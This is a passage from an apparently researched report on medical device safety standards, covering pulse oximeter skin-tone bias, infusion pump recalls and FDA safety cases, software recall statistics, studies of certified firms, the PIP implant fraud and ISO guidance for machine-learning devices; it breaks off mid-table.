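The oximeter committee took about six years to respond to the hospital study of 2020 but 21 years to respond to the laboratory study of 2005, probably mainly because the later study concerned patients. Laboratory researchers had shown that oximeters misread dark skin when oxygen was low, and Sjoding and colleagues showed how often this happened to hospital patients. The FDA then began to prepare its own limits, which gave manufacturers a reason to want an updated ISO standard. This explanation is partly a guess, since the introduction to the 2026 edition attributes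 the revision to changes in related electrical standards and does not give skin tone as a reason.

Outside researchers could find both faults because they had something to measure. They could play an alarm and ask a nurse what it meant. Hospitals already tested the arterial blood of seriously ill patients, so Sjoding and colleagues could check oximeters against existing records without help from manufacturers. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether a company chose a sensible limit for acceptable risk under ISO 14971, because they have no comparable measurement to check it against.

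Even a clear measurement had no effect on the standards until a committee agreed to act on it. Both committees revised their standards for other reasons before they acted on the measurements. IEC's committee reopened the alarm standard in 2012 but did not change the melodies, and ISO's published a new edition of the pulse oximeter standard in 2017 that did not require a check for skin-tone bias.

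It is too early to know whether the new oximeter rules will help patients, and they won't cover some devices. Companies can sell oximeters for fitness or aviation without FDA clearance. AdvaMed warned that people already buy these for medical use, and argued that expensive tests would push more manufacturers of home oximeters into that market. AdvaMed had an interest in cheaper tests, but the risk is real because a stricter standard doesn't protect patients who use oximeters it doesn't cover.

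## Infusion pumps: when the FDA asked for more than conformity

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and nutrients into a patient's body at a set rate, had faults in their software, screens, batteries and casings, while the trouble with pulse oximeters came down to one fault that a better test could catch. The pumps have a dedicated international safety standard, IEC 60601-2-24, and manufacturers could also follow general ones such as ISO 14971. Yet the pumps failed so often that in 2010 the FDA began asking manufacturers for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular pump is safe enough for its intended use.

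### 56,000 reports and 87 recalls

The FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, according to its *White Paper* (2010). They included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). A report does not prove that the pump caused the harm, and some events were due to user error. US healthcare settings had more than two million pumps in 2006, so there was roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps.

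Manufacturers also carried out 87 recalls in those five years. Fourteen were Class I, the most serious kind, meaning that using the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious injury or death.

The FDA described three main types of failure:

- **Software.** Some pumps did not sound an alarm when something went wrong, and others sounded one for no reason. Software errors also made pumps deliver too much or too little.
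- **Confusing screens.** Some pumps did not make clear whether the nurse should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A 70 kg patient weighs 154 pounds, so the wrong unit would more than double a dose based on weight.
- **Mechanical and electrical faults.** Casings broke in routine use, batteries failed early, and some pumps gave off sparks or caught fire.

In *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, Wassyng, Singh and colleagues treat this record as evidence that a good development process does not guarantee a good product. They point to patient deaths from buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. Commercial tools can easily detect such errors. The record is weaker evidence against IEC 62304, because that standard appeared only in 2006 and hospitals were still using older pumps. The FDA's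 counts also do not separate pumps that met a given standard from those that did not.

### One key press, two digits

The Alaris SE pump, sold by Cardinal Health, had a touch-sensitive keypad that sometimes registered one press as two, a fault called key bounce. In an example from the FDA's *Safety Information about the Alaris Signature Edition Gold Infusion Pump Seizure*, a nurse enters a rate of 4 millilitres per hour and the pump registers 44. A 100-millilitre bag that should last 25 hours would then run out in about two and a quarter.

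FDA inspectors found serious manufacturing and quality violations in February 2006, and the agency's laboratories confirmed the key bounce. The company began a Class I recall on 10 August. Two weeks later, US marshals seized the affected pumps at the company's facility, but hospitals kept theirs because the FDA feared a shortage.

The FDA's *Class 1 Recall* notice passed on the company's instructions for working around the fault until a repair was ready. Nurses were to stand squarely in front of the keypad, listen for one beep per digit and compare the screen with the prescription. For high-risk drugs, they were to ask a colleague to check the settings. Before leaving the room, they were to make sure the drip didn't look too fast or too slow. ISO 14971 ranks such instructions last among risk controls, yet here they were the main protection against an elevenfold overdose. The recall stayed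 open until July 2010, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Alaris SE Pump (formerly Signature Edition Infusion Pump)*.

### The 2010 initiative

Baxter's Colleague pump had an even longer history of problems. The FDA had been trying to get them fixed since 1999, according to its *Questions and Answers About the Baxter Colleague Recall, Refund, and Replacement Action*. It seized pumps in 2005, and a court-approved agreement stopped US sales in 2006. The pump had seven Class I recalls between 2005 and 2009. That is half the total for all infusion pumps, if the FDA counted both the same way, although the agency said problems had occurred "across the board".

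In April 2010 Baxter proposed to finish its corrections in 2013. The FDA instead ordered it to recall and destroy every Colleague pump in use in the United States, perhaps 200,000 of them. Baxter expected this to cost $400 million to $600 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA orders Baxter International to recall and destroy faulty hospital pumps* (2010).

A week before that order, the FDA had launched a wider initiative, conceding that handling pump failures case by case had not worked. It wrote to all pump manufacturers, offered to check their software before they applied for clearance, and published draft guidance that recommended safety cases. It planned to turn the guidance into a special control, which would have obliged companies to follow it or do something equivalent. But the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), contains only recommendations.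 Wassyng and colleagues call the request for a safety case a "(strong) recommendation", presumably because few companies would want to test whether the FDA would clear a pump without one.

The FDA still encourages companies to declare conformity with recognised standards, but under its guidance the safety case should also explain why any standard the company relies on is appropriate for that pump. The safety case should also justify the acceptability criteria for the pump's safety controls, so a company that sets its own limits under ISO 14971 has to defend them to a reviewer. The FDA gives no single figure for how accurately a pump must deliver fluid, so the company chooses one and argues that it suits the pump's intended drugs and patients.

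### A safety case for key bounce

British industries had used safety cases for decades before the FDA adopted them, and some frontier AI developers have since adopted them too. In *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, Weinstock and Goodenough (2009) worked out part of a case for an imaginary infusion pump, with help from FDA staff and Sherman Eagles, co-chair of the American software committee.

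They use a battery alarm to explain why a requirement and a passed test may not be enough. Suppose a company requires its pump to sound an alarm at least ten minutes before the battery runs out. Tests can show that the alarm sounds on time, but not that a nurse on a busy ward will hear it or that ten minutes is long enough for her to reach the pump. A safety case must also address those questions because it starts from the danger to the patient.

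The same method applies to key bounce. The table follows one line of the argument, in simplified form.

| Part of the argument | What the manufacturer states |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The pump is safe for use on patients |
| Sub-claim | The pump has safeguards against unsafe programming |
| Narrower sub-claim | The values in the pump are those the nurse meant to enter |
| Narrower still | The keypad's design protects against bounce |
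| Narrowest | Problems traced to bounce are absent or acceptably rare |
| Evidence | Design documents, tests of the keypad and its software, and logs of errors in use |
| Assumptions | The pump has a barcode reader, and drugs and patients' wristbands carry barcodes |

Other parts of the argument cover hazards such as one finger pressing two keys. Weinstock and Goodenough also state that a pump cannot correct a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug, so the reviewer can see that the manufacturer's argument does not cover that error.

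A reviewer first checks that every claim connects to the top one and ends in evidence. The reviewer must then decide whether the evidence is good enough, which is harder. The error logs, for instance, contain only mistakes that someone noticed, and a newly designed pump has no logs. Tests on new keypads could miss bounce that develops with wear.

The reviewer also has to ask what "acceptably rare" means. Suppose a keypad registers one press in 100,000 twice, a fault called key bounce, and nurses at one hospital start 200 infusions a day with ten presses each (invented figures). They make 730,000 presses a year, so the pumps will double a digit about seven times. The nurses may catch all seven errors, or one may reach a patient on morphine. The FDA lists failed protection against key bounce as an example of a hazard, but sets no limit on how often key bounce may happen.

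A fix can also create a hazard. The pump could ignore a second signal that arrives too soon after the first, but a nurse who quickly types 44 might then get 4. The FDA therefore asks companies to consider dangers that the safety controls introduce. It also recommends that companies argue separately, in what is called a confidence case, that their search for hazards was complete.

### TIR38: standardising the form

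AAMI turned this experience into a technical information report, TIR38, first published in 2014 as *Medical device safety assurance case report guidance*. The FDA had spent two years working on argument structures for its own guidance and for AAMI's reports. According to the contents list at Standards.ie, the report includes a model case for a generic device, sections on challenging a case and on common mistakes, and an infusion pump template from AdvaMed.

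The FDA recognised the second edition in July 2019. *FDA Recognizes Standards for Medical Device Interoperability, Safety Assurance Cases* (Mulero, 2019) reports that it was the first document on safety cases in the agency's database of recognised standards. AAMI argued for the method on the grounds that FDA reviewers often face thousands of pages of design documents without a summary of why the designers think the product is safe.

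A company can now cite TIR38 to show that it built its argument in an accepted way. The citation may save a reviewer time, but it isn't evidence that the keypad works. AAMI describes the report as a framework for applying "experience, insight, and judgment", and a committee cannot exercise that judgement for a pump that nobody has designed yet.

Wassyng and colleagues think committees could do more. They propose that manufacturers, academics and regulators jointly write a nearly complete safety case for each type of product, including the evidence required and the criteria it must meet. Each company would then fill in the details of its own device. For example, the template could include the claim that a pump's software is free of common errors such as buffer overflows, and require the results of an automated code check as evidence. The committee would have to agree on acceptance criteria,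 which ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 largely omit. Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that showing the idea is feasible will take much more work, and that any template invites "mindless compliance".

### Did pumps become safer?

The FDA tried safety cases on 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* page, manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but the FDA cleared more pumps and companies withdrew fewer submissions. The agency's own review time did not change significantly. These results could reflect better pump designs or only better explanations of them.

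The agency also inspected all 20 registered pump manufacturers and reported that its findings improved over time, but it did not report whether fewer patients were harmed. Even if fewer were, it would be hard to attribute the decline to safety cases, because the inspections, the software checks and the removal of Baxter's pumps happened in the same years. In February 2026 the FDA's *Infusion Pumps* page still gave the number of adverse events for 2005 to 2009.

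Serious recalls continued. In 2020 the manufacturer BD recalled 774,000 Alaris devices because of software, system and use-related errors, according to *BD Issues Class I Recall of Alaris System Infusion Pumps* in ONS Voice, a news site for cancer nurses. Another Class I recall, in 2021, covered 145,492 Alaris pump modules whose keys could stick or stop responding. ONS Voice reported that BD had received 79 complaints of the keypad lifting after fluid got in.

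The FDA asks for a safety case when a company submits a new or modified pump, so an old design can stay in hospitals for years without one. These recalls therefore do not prove that safety cases failed. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Alaris Pump Module Model 8100* (2012) concerns an earlier fault in the same model and lists a clearance number from 1995.

### Cost, persuasion and the reviewer's skill

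Manufacturers disputed the FDA's estimate of the work involved. The agency first allowed one hour for each of the 56 hazards in its draft guidance, then doubled the allowance after a complaint. In the FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2014), one commenter estimated ten hours per hazard for an experienced team. Another found an average of 12.83 person-months in an informal survey of manufacturers. The table assumes 160 hours in a month and uses the FDA's rate of $65 an hour.

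| Source of estimate | Hours per safety case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | 112 | $7,280 |
| Commenter with an experienced team | 560 | $36,400 |
| Average in the informal survey | About 2,050 | About $133,000 |

The FDA based its hourly rate on the pay of marketing managers and lawyers, which is odd because engineers would write most of the document. It told commenters that most of the effort goes into finding and controlling hazards, which the law already required. That is a fair answer to part of the concern about cost. But if companies needed a year of someone's time, either they had not been doing the required work or the argument is much harder to write than the FDA assumed. Even the highest answer in the survey, 36 person-months, would cost less than $400,000 at the FDA's rate. That is very little compared with Baxter's bill, but the comparison is relevant only if safety cases prevent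 recalls.

A more basic objection is that a company writes its safety case to get a product cleared. Wassyng and colleagues report that many companies write the case after developing the device, solely to convince a regulator. In the industrial cases the researchers had seen, companies often broke a claim into smaller ones without explaining why the smaller claims, if true, would establish the larger one. The cases were proprietary, so the researchers could not cite them.

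The FDA responds by asking manufacturers to build the safety case as they develop the device and to check its arguments against reports from pumps already in use. Those reports are valuable because the manufacturer does not control all of that evidence. But the FDA keeps safety cases as confidential as the rest of a submission, so outside researchers cannot examine them the way they examined alarm sounds and oximeters.

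Much therefore depends on the FDA's reviewers. Wassyng and colleagues warn that reviewers will struggle to learn where arguments tend to go wrong if every company structures its case differently. TIR38 and shared templates could help. According to the FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), the agency did not plan to hire more reviewers for safety cases and expected its existing staff to finish within the usual time limits. Review times did not change in the pilot. This may be because a clear argument is quicker to check than a pile of design documents, or because reviewers had no time to test the argument thoroughly.

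## What recall records and certification studies show about safety

The FDA's records of medical device recalls go back more than forty years, and researchers have used them to count recalls caused by software. Software's share of recalls roughly doubled between the 1990s and the years after IEC 62304 appeared in 2006. The records do not show which manufacturers followed the standard, so the increase does not mean that it failed. Better evidence on process standards comes from outside medicine, where researchers have compared certified companies with similar uncertified ones.

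A recall does not always take a device out of use. The FDA also counts corrections, such as repairs and software updates.

### Software recalls since 1983

Wallace and Kuhn, in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, examined 383 software recalls from 1983 to 1997. They give total recalls only for fiscal years 1983 to 1991, when software accounted for 165 of 2,792 (6%). None of the failures they studied had killed or seriously injured anyone, so their data leave out accidents like those with the Therac-25.

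The FDA's descriptions were detailed enough to identify the type of fault in 342 cases. Faulty logic accounted for 43% and calculation errors for 24%. In 109 cases, the descriptions also showed what had triggered the fault. One ventilator, for instance, could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. A single condition or a pair of conditions was enough to trigger all but three of the 109 faults.

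This suggests testing every pair of values rather than every combination. A device with 20 settings, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations, which is far too many to try, but only 19,000 pairs. Each test run covers 190 pairs, and Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that covers all 19,000 in 180 runs. A committee could write such a test into a standard, whereas IEC 62304 largely leaves the choice of tests to the company. The 109 cases may make the method look better than it is, though, because a fault with a simple trigger is easier to describe in a recall notice.

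The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 of 3,140 recalls from 1992 to 1998, or 7.7%, to software. In 192 of those cases, or 79%, the manufacturer introduced the defect while changing software after its first release. This is probably the best support for IEC 62304 in the recall data, because the standard requires companies to control such changes. However, the figure does not show how many of the defects better controls would have prevented.

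Later researchers used larger databases. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) began with 13,413 entries for 2006 to 2011. One fault can produce a separate entry for each model it affects, so they merged the duplicates, which left 5,294 recalls. They searched the descriptions for 461 computer-related terms, reviewed the results by hand, and attributed 778 recalls, about 15%, to software. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, which used the FDA's weekly enforcement reports, gives a similar share for part of the same period.

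Ronquillo and Zuckerman (2017) counted 627 devices, with 1.4 million units, that companies recalled from 2011 to 2015 mainly because of software defects. Twelve of the devices had recalls in the highest risk class. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025), the newest large series, examines the recorded causes of recalls for devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

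| Source | Period | Software recalls | All recalls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and Kuhn | Fiscal years 1983–1991 | 165 | 2,792 | 6% |
| FDA | 1992–1998 | 242 | 3,140 | 7.7% |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | 2006–2011 | 778 | 5,294 | 14.7% |
| *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* | January 2009–May 2011 | 279 | 1,845 | 15.1% |
| Ronquillo and Zuckerman | 2011–2015 | 627 devices | Not given | – |
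| Chen and colleagues | 27 years, to about 2024 | 3,715 | 43,100 | 9% |

The last row does not show that software improved. Chen and colleagues seem to have counted database entries separately, whereas Alemzadeh and colleagues merged them. Chen and colleagues also covered a much longer period and relied on the causes recorded in the database, which may list several for one recall. When they instead counted every recall of a software product and every recall notice that mentioned software, they found 9,639, or about 22% of the total.

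The share of defects that came from later changes also depends on how researchers classify them. Only 283 of the 3,715 software recalls, or 7.6%, have a cause with "change" in its name, whereas the FDA attributed 79% of software recalls in the 1990s to later changes. Companies may have become much better at updating software, but a recall coded as "software design" could easily concern a design error that arrived in an update. Wallace and Kuhn studied recalls that largely overlap with the FDA's, yet they put only 6% of faults in the category for the impact of changes. They classified a bad change to a counting routine, for example, as a calculation error.

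### Why the rise after 2006 says little about IEC 62304

The simplest explanation for the rise is that devices contained more software. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of devices contain software in one decade and 40% in the next, and that makers recall one in 20 of those devices for software faults in both decades. Software recalls per 1,000 devices double from 10 to 20, although the software is as reliable as before. If IEC 62304 had cut the rate of faults by a quarter, software recalls would still have risen by half, from 10 to 15.

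The FDA also changed how it handled recalls. In 2010 it began an effort to process them faster and communicate them better, according to an FDA (2014) report on ten years of recalls. In January 2017 it started posting recalls when a company acted, before deciding how serious they were. A single company can also swing yearly totals. RAPS found 557 entries for Class I recalls, the most serious kind, in 2014 and 77 in 2015, but 412 of the 2014 entries came from one packaging problem.

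A successful standard could increase recalls. A company that follows IEC 62304 carefully when it investigates problem reports may find defects that a careless rival misses. A company may also be more willing to announce a recall if it can fix the problem with an update instead of replacing thousands of machines. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that manufacturers dealt with 80% of software recalls by issuing a new version or a patch.

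Recall counts also give small and large problems equal weight. Software caused 64% of the computer-related recalls in that study, but only 19% of the recalled devices. The official risk class does not always match the harm either. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* that the DePuy ASR metal hip implant had only a Class II recall but did more damage to public health than a surgical stapler with a Class I recall. The maker of Essure, a contraceptive implant, withdrew it without a formal recall.

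A better study would compare two groups over the same period. *Post-Market Surveillance of Software Medical Devices*, by Everhart and Stern, came closer to this by following 13,186 devices that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2018. It classed a device as containing software if the word "software" appeared in the device's public summary. Within two years, companies had issued Class I or II recalls for 8.1% of the devices with software and 3.6% of the others. The database does not record how many units of each device hospitals use, so the study could not determine whether devices with software failed more often per use. It also compared devices with software to devices without it, so it does not show whether software developed under IEC 62304 is safer than software developed without that standard.

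None of these series includes that information. Wallace and Kuhn recommended code inspections, change control and other good practices, but acknowledged that they could not tell which of these the manufacturers had already used. Later data have the same gap, so nobody can tell which recalls after 2006 came from companies that followed the standard.

### Why the strictest review goes with the most recalls

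Studies of the FDA's two main routes to market for medical devices show that a simple comparison can mislead. Most class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval (PMA), which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical trials. The 510(k) route requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to an older one.

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen's *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011) covers 113 high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009. Eighty of the devices, or 71%, came through 510(k) and 21 through PMA. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen concluded that the FDA's process needed reform. But the FDA clears far more devices through 510(k) than it approves through PMA, so most recalls would involve 510(k) devices even if both kinds were equally safe.

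Dubin and colleagues corrected for this by following every device from the day it reached the market. They covered 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared and 310 that it approved from 2008 to 2017, and counted recalls through 2019.

| Result | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

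The hazard of recall was 2.7 times as high for PMA devices as for 510(k) devices, and the hazard of a Class I recall was 7.3 times as high. "Hazard" here is the statistical term for the rate at which companies recall devices that they have not recalled before, which is unrelated to its meaning in ISO 14971.

Taken literally, this would suggest that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. The real explanation is probably confounding by risk, which means that the danger of the device affects both the review it gets and its chance of recall. Suppose that companies eventually recall 10% of simple devices after a light review, and would recall 60% of complex implants after the same review. A strict review catches half the faulty implants, so companies recall only 30% of them. A researcher who sees 30% for strict review and 10% for light review could conclude that strict review tripled the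 risk, when it had halved it. (These figures are also invented.)

Doctors and regulators also watch implants more closely after approval, so they find more of the faults. Dubin and colleagues mention both explanations, although their data cannot separate them.

Any study of IEC 62304 would have the same problem. The standard requires the most work for class C, the most dangerous software, so a higher recall rate there than in class A would be weak evidence about the value of the extra work.

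### What predicts a recall

If regulators could tell from an application which devices would fail, they could write better entry requirements. In *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of failure in 193 devices that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023. According to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026), companies had begun serious recalls of 68 of these devices (35.2%) and Class I recalls of 20 by July 2025.

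Few characteristics were consistently linked to these recalls. Companies issued serious recalls for 46.7% of life-supporting or life-sustaining devices and 30.1% of the others, which again reflects how dangerous the devices are. Recalls were also more common among devices that the FDA had told companies to keep studying after approval, perhaps because the agency already had doubts about them. Class I recalls were more common for devices whose main trial had no control group. Mooghali and colleagues concluded that premarket review alone is a poor guide to later safety. Half of the recalls came more than 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials typically followed patients for six to nine months.

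Causes that existed before the device went on sale accounted for 71.7% of the recalls. Design or selection problems made up 37.2% and process control problems 18.6%. Quality and risk management standards are meant to prevent these kinds of faults, and US law already required the companies to run a quality system. Those systems did not prevent these faults, though they may have prevented others that never led to a recall.

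Researchers have found stronger predictors among 510(k) devices. For each new device, the company cites one or more older ones, called predicates, that it says the new device resembles. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices, of which companies recalled 11.4%. The chance of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for the 0.8% of devices that cited three or more predicates with recalls still in progress. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) reports that devices based on a predicate with a Class I recall had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall that matched devices had. Some of this may be due to the type of product, since a new infusion pump will usually cite an older pump. But a committee or regulator could turn the finding into a precise rule, such as a ban on citing a recalled predicate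 unless the company shows that the new design doesn't have the same fault.

The nearest thing to evidence about process standards in medicine comes from factory inspections. FDA inspectors normally examine a manufacturer's procedures and records rather than test its devices. In a review of earlier research, *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) reports that bad inspection results predict future recalls. This supports the idea that poor processes lead to poor products. It could also mean that badly run companies neglect both their paperwork and their devices, or that an inspection prompts a company to recall a device it would otherwise have left on sale.

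### Certified and uncertified companies

The recall studies lack a comparison group, but researchers outside medicine have used company certificates to create one. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied what happened to employees after companies in California adopted ISO 9001, the general quality management standard on which the medical device version, ISO 13485, builds.

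Companies that seek certification may already be better run than others. Suppose that certified factories have 6 injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified ones have 10. The certificate seems to prevent 4 injuries. But if the certified factories had only 7 injuries before they adopted the standard, and the others had 10 throughout, then 3 of the 4 come from selection and only 1 from the standard. (The figures are invented.)

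Levine and Toffel dealt with this by estimating each company's chance of adopting ISO 9001 from its earlier characteristics, including its past injury costs, and pairing adopters with non-adopters that had a similar chance. Only about 0.6% of companies adopted the standard in a given year. In the matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies, injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but total injury costs did not.

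Injury costs are a difficult measure of safety because a few large claims dominate them. Average annual injury costs in the data used for matching were about $8,000, but the highest was almost $28 million. One severe accident could therefore hide an improvement elsewhere. ISO 9001 is also designed to make products consistent, so any benefit to workers would be a side effect.

The adopters were also far less likely to go out of business, and their sales, employment and pay grew faster. The standard may have helped them win customers. But such large differences also suggest that the adopters may have had better managers or prospects that the matching did not capture, in which case selection would explain some of the fall in injuries too.

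Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel asked the same question about OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace health and safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced. OHSAS 18001 is meant to prevent injuries, so it is a closer test of whether a process standard can reduce harm. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, they linked certification records to US government data on workplace injuries. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that certification then reduced injuries further.

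This is the best evidence in favour of process standards, and it concerns a standard that, like ISO 14971, requires an organisation to find hazards, control them and check the results. However, an employer sees its injured workers and usually pays more for insurance if many are injured. A device maker may never hear about a patient whose monitor gave a wrong reading, so the device maker has less information and may have less reason to act. Both studies also concern companies that chose to be certified, and a company that adopts a standard only because a regulator expects it may do the minimum.

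### Private and public standards compared

Even if a standard reduces harm, a government agency might have written a stricter one. Ross Cheit's *Setting Safety Standards* (1990) compares private and public rules for four hazards: grain elevators, woodstoves, gas space heaters and aviation fires. Cheit found that private standards were not always weaker, despite industry's influence on the committees. Private bodies often acted before a hazard became a public scandal and kept revising their standards, while agencies tended to act after something had gone wrong and were slow to change their rules.

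Four cases are too few to show how often private committees do better. Cheit also compared the rules and how organisations wrote them, but did not measure how many injuries each rule prevented. The history of medical devices partly fits the argument. The FDA took four years to bring one subclause on electrode wires into force, but the private committee for pulse oximeters was also slow. It acted on skin-tone bias only after hospital research and pressure from the FDA, so the threat of public rules seems to have improved the private one.

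### The PIP breast implants

A standard can also fail because a company only pretends to follow it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a European safety certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland announced its audits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010 after reports of ruptured implants, and a French court convicted the company's founder in 2013.

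A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that inspecting the manufacturer's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the industrial silicone. In *Schmitt* (2017) the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted the same year, requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

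The PIP fraud could have happened even under perfect clauses on suppliers and materials, because the fault lay in the checking. We cannot tell from one fraud how common such failures are, but auditors may also misjudge honest companies. Under the Medical Device Regulation, expert panels review notified bodies' assessments of some new high-risk devices, and *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* reports that the panels disagreed with the assessments in most cases. Certificates are therefore weaker evidence of safety than studies assume when they treat every certified company as compliant.

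### A study that could measure the effect

No published study seems to compare device makers that follow IEC 62304 or ISO 14971 with similar makers that do not. The workplace research shows that a process standard can reduce injuries, and the FDA traced some recalls to software changes, which IEC 62304 addresses. The medical standards plausibly prevent harm, but nobody has measured how much.

Researchers could find out by recording which standards each company declared in its FDA application, then comparing products of the same type and age. Reading thousands of applications used to be too slow. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes a system that extracts details from 510(k) documents and links them to reports of harm. It agreed with human readers about 80% of the time on most details, while the readers agreed with one another about 86% of the time.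 The system could also extract the declared standards. However, most makers of risky software may now declare conformity with IEC 62304, which would leave few companies to compare them with.

Products would also need equal time on the market for a fair comparison of recall rates. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, which covers devices cleared from 2008 to 2023, reports lower recall rates for the newest ones, but warns that this may partly be because companies have had less time to recall them.

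An experiment would avoid most of these problems. Everhart and Stern suggest that the FDA could audit randomly selected software devices to check that they perform as intended. The agency could go further and thoroughly audit randomly selected manufacturers against IEC 62304, then compare their products with those of the manufacturers it did not select. Random selection would prevent better-run companies from choosing to be in the audited group. This would measure the effect of enforcing the standard, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

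Recalls would be a poor measure of success, at least at first, because the audits would uncover faults and so lead to more recalls. Injuries per device in use would be a better measure. Everhart and Stern want insurers' records to include each device's identification number, which would supply the missing count of devices in use.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 8.1% of software devices have a serious problem within two years, the recall rate Everhart and Stern found, and strict enforcement would cut this by a fifth, to about 6.5%. Researchers would need roughly 4,000 devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Everhart and Stern found only 2,896 software devices in five medical specialties over eleven years. If enforcement halved the problems instead, about 540 devices in each group would be enough.

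## Extending the medical device standards to machine learning

A machine learning model learns its rules from examples, so its makers cannot simply read the code to see why it classifies one X-ray as normal and another as diseased. The medical device committees kept the risk process in ISO 14971 and added guidance on the new ways such software can go wrong. They took six years to produce an international text, which excludes large language models and other generative AI.

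### From a white paper to an ISO specification

AAMI and BSI held workshops in the United States and Britain, then published a white paper in May 2020. It recommended guidance on applying ISO 14971 to AI, according to BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023). BSI lists participants from device makers, the FDA, the American Medical Association and hospitals, among others. The American group for the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 had no hospital members.

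AAMI set up an AI committee with members from BSI, the FDA and developers of machine learning, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A small task force of that committee wrote the first text, CR34971, which AAMI published in 2022. According to TechNation, another trade magazine, the task force searched for published accounts of machine learning failures in several industries and read unpublished drafts from the general AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Pat Baird of Philips, a member of the task force, co-chaired the AAMI committee.

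CR34971 is a consensus report, which AAMI can issue without the years of formal procedure that a standard requires. Such reports rest on the knowledge of a select group, but the full committee approved this one and BSI's risk experts reviewed it. TechNation reported that the FDA recognised it around the start of 2023, the first time the agency had recognised a document about AI. FDA staff had helped develop it.

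| Document | Type | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CR34971 | AAMI consensus report | 2022 |
| TIR34971 | AAMI technical information report | March 2023 |
| BS/AAMI 34971 | British Standard, published as a guide | May 2023 |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | ISO technical specification | June 2026 |

The joint working group behind ISO 14971, still led by Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips, turned the AAMI and BSI text into the ISO specification. ISO (2024) registered a committee draft in January 2024. A final draft went to a vote from August to November 2025, and a revised one from February to May 2026.

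Generative AI spread during this process. In *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage in Forthcoming ISO TS* (Schmitt, 2024), Baird called TIR34971 "a snapshot in time" and said its writers were debating whether to cover generative AI. The catalogue summary of the 2025 draft doesn't mention excluding it (ISO, 2025), but the page for the published specification states that it does not apply to devices using large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). The maker of a chatbot that suggests diagnoses therefore has to work from ISO 14971 without this guidance.

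### New ways to fail

Suppose a company is building a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. (The example and its figures are invented.) The guidance covers several problems that the company might not expect from ordinary software:

- **Data.** The doctors who labelled the training X-rays may have made mistakes, or the images may be clearer than those the model will see in use.
- **Bias.** BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a system that learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by the snow behind the wolves. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so the model might learn to spot drains and miss patients whom nobody has treated yet.
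- **Drift.** A hospital buys new scanners or starts to see different patients, and the model becomes less accurate although nobody has changed it.
- **Over-trust.** A busy or unsure doctor stops checking the model's answers.
- **Adaptation.** A model that keeps learning after sale may get worse, or start to do something its maker never intended.

ISO 14971 can handle all of these. For the lung model, the hazard is a wrong result, the hazardous situation is a doctor relying on it, and the harm is a collapsed lung that nobody treats in time. The ISO specification adds no steps to the process and no requirements to the standard. It also keeps the medical definition of risk, although the general AI standards use ISO 31000's.

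Van Vroonhoven told Schmitt that the document's treatment of data was "mainly to create awareness". This aim is modest but sensible, because a company cannot control a risk it has not thought of. Baird was less sure about the lists and wondered whether an incomplete one was better than none.

### One diagnostic model, step by step

The table shows how the process applies to the lung model. It combines Greenlight Guru's summary of TIR34971 with the last draft of the specification from ISO (2026).

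| Step | What the guidance supplies | What the company decides |
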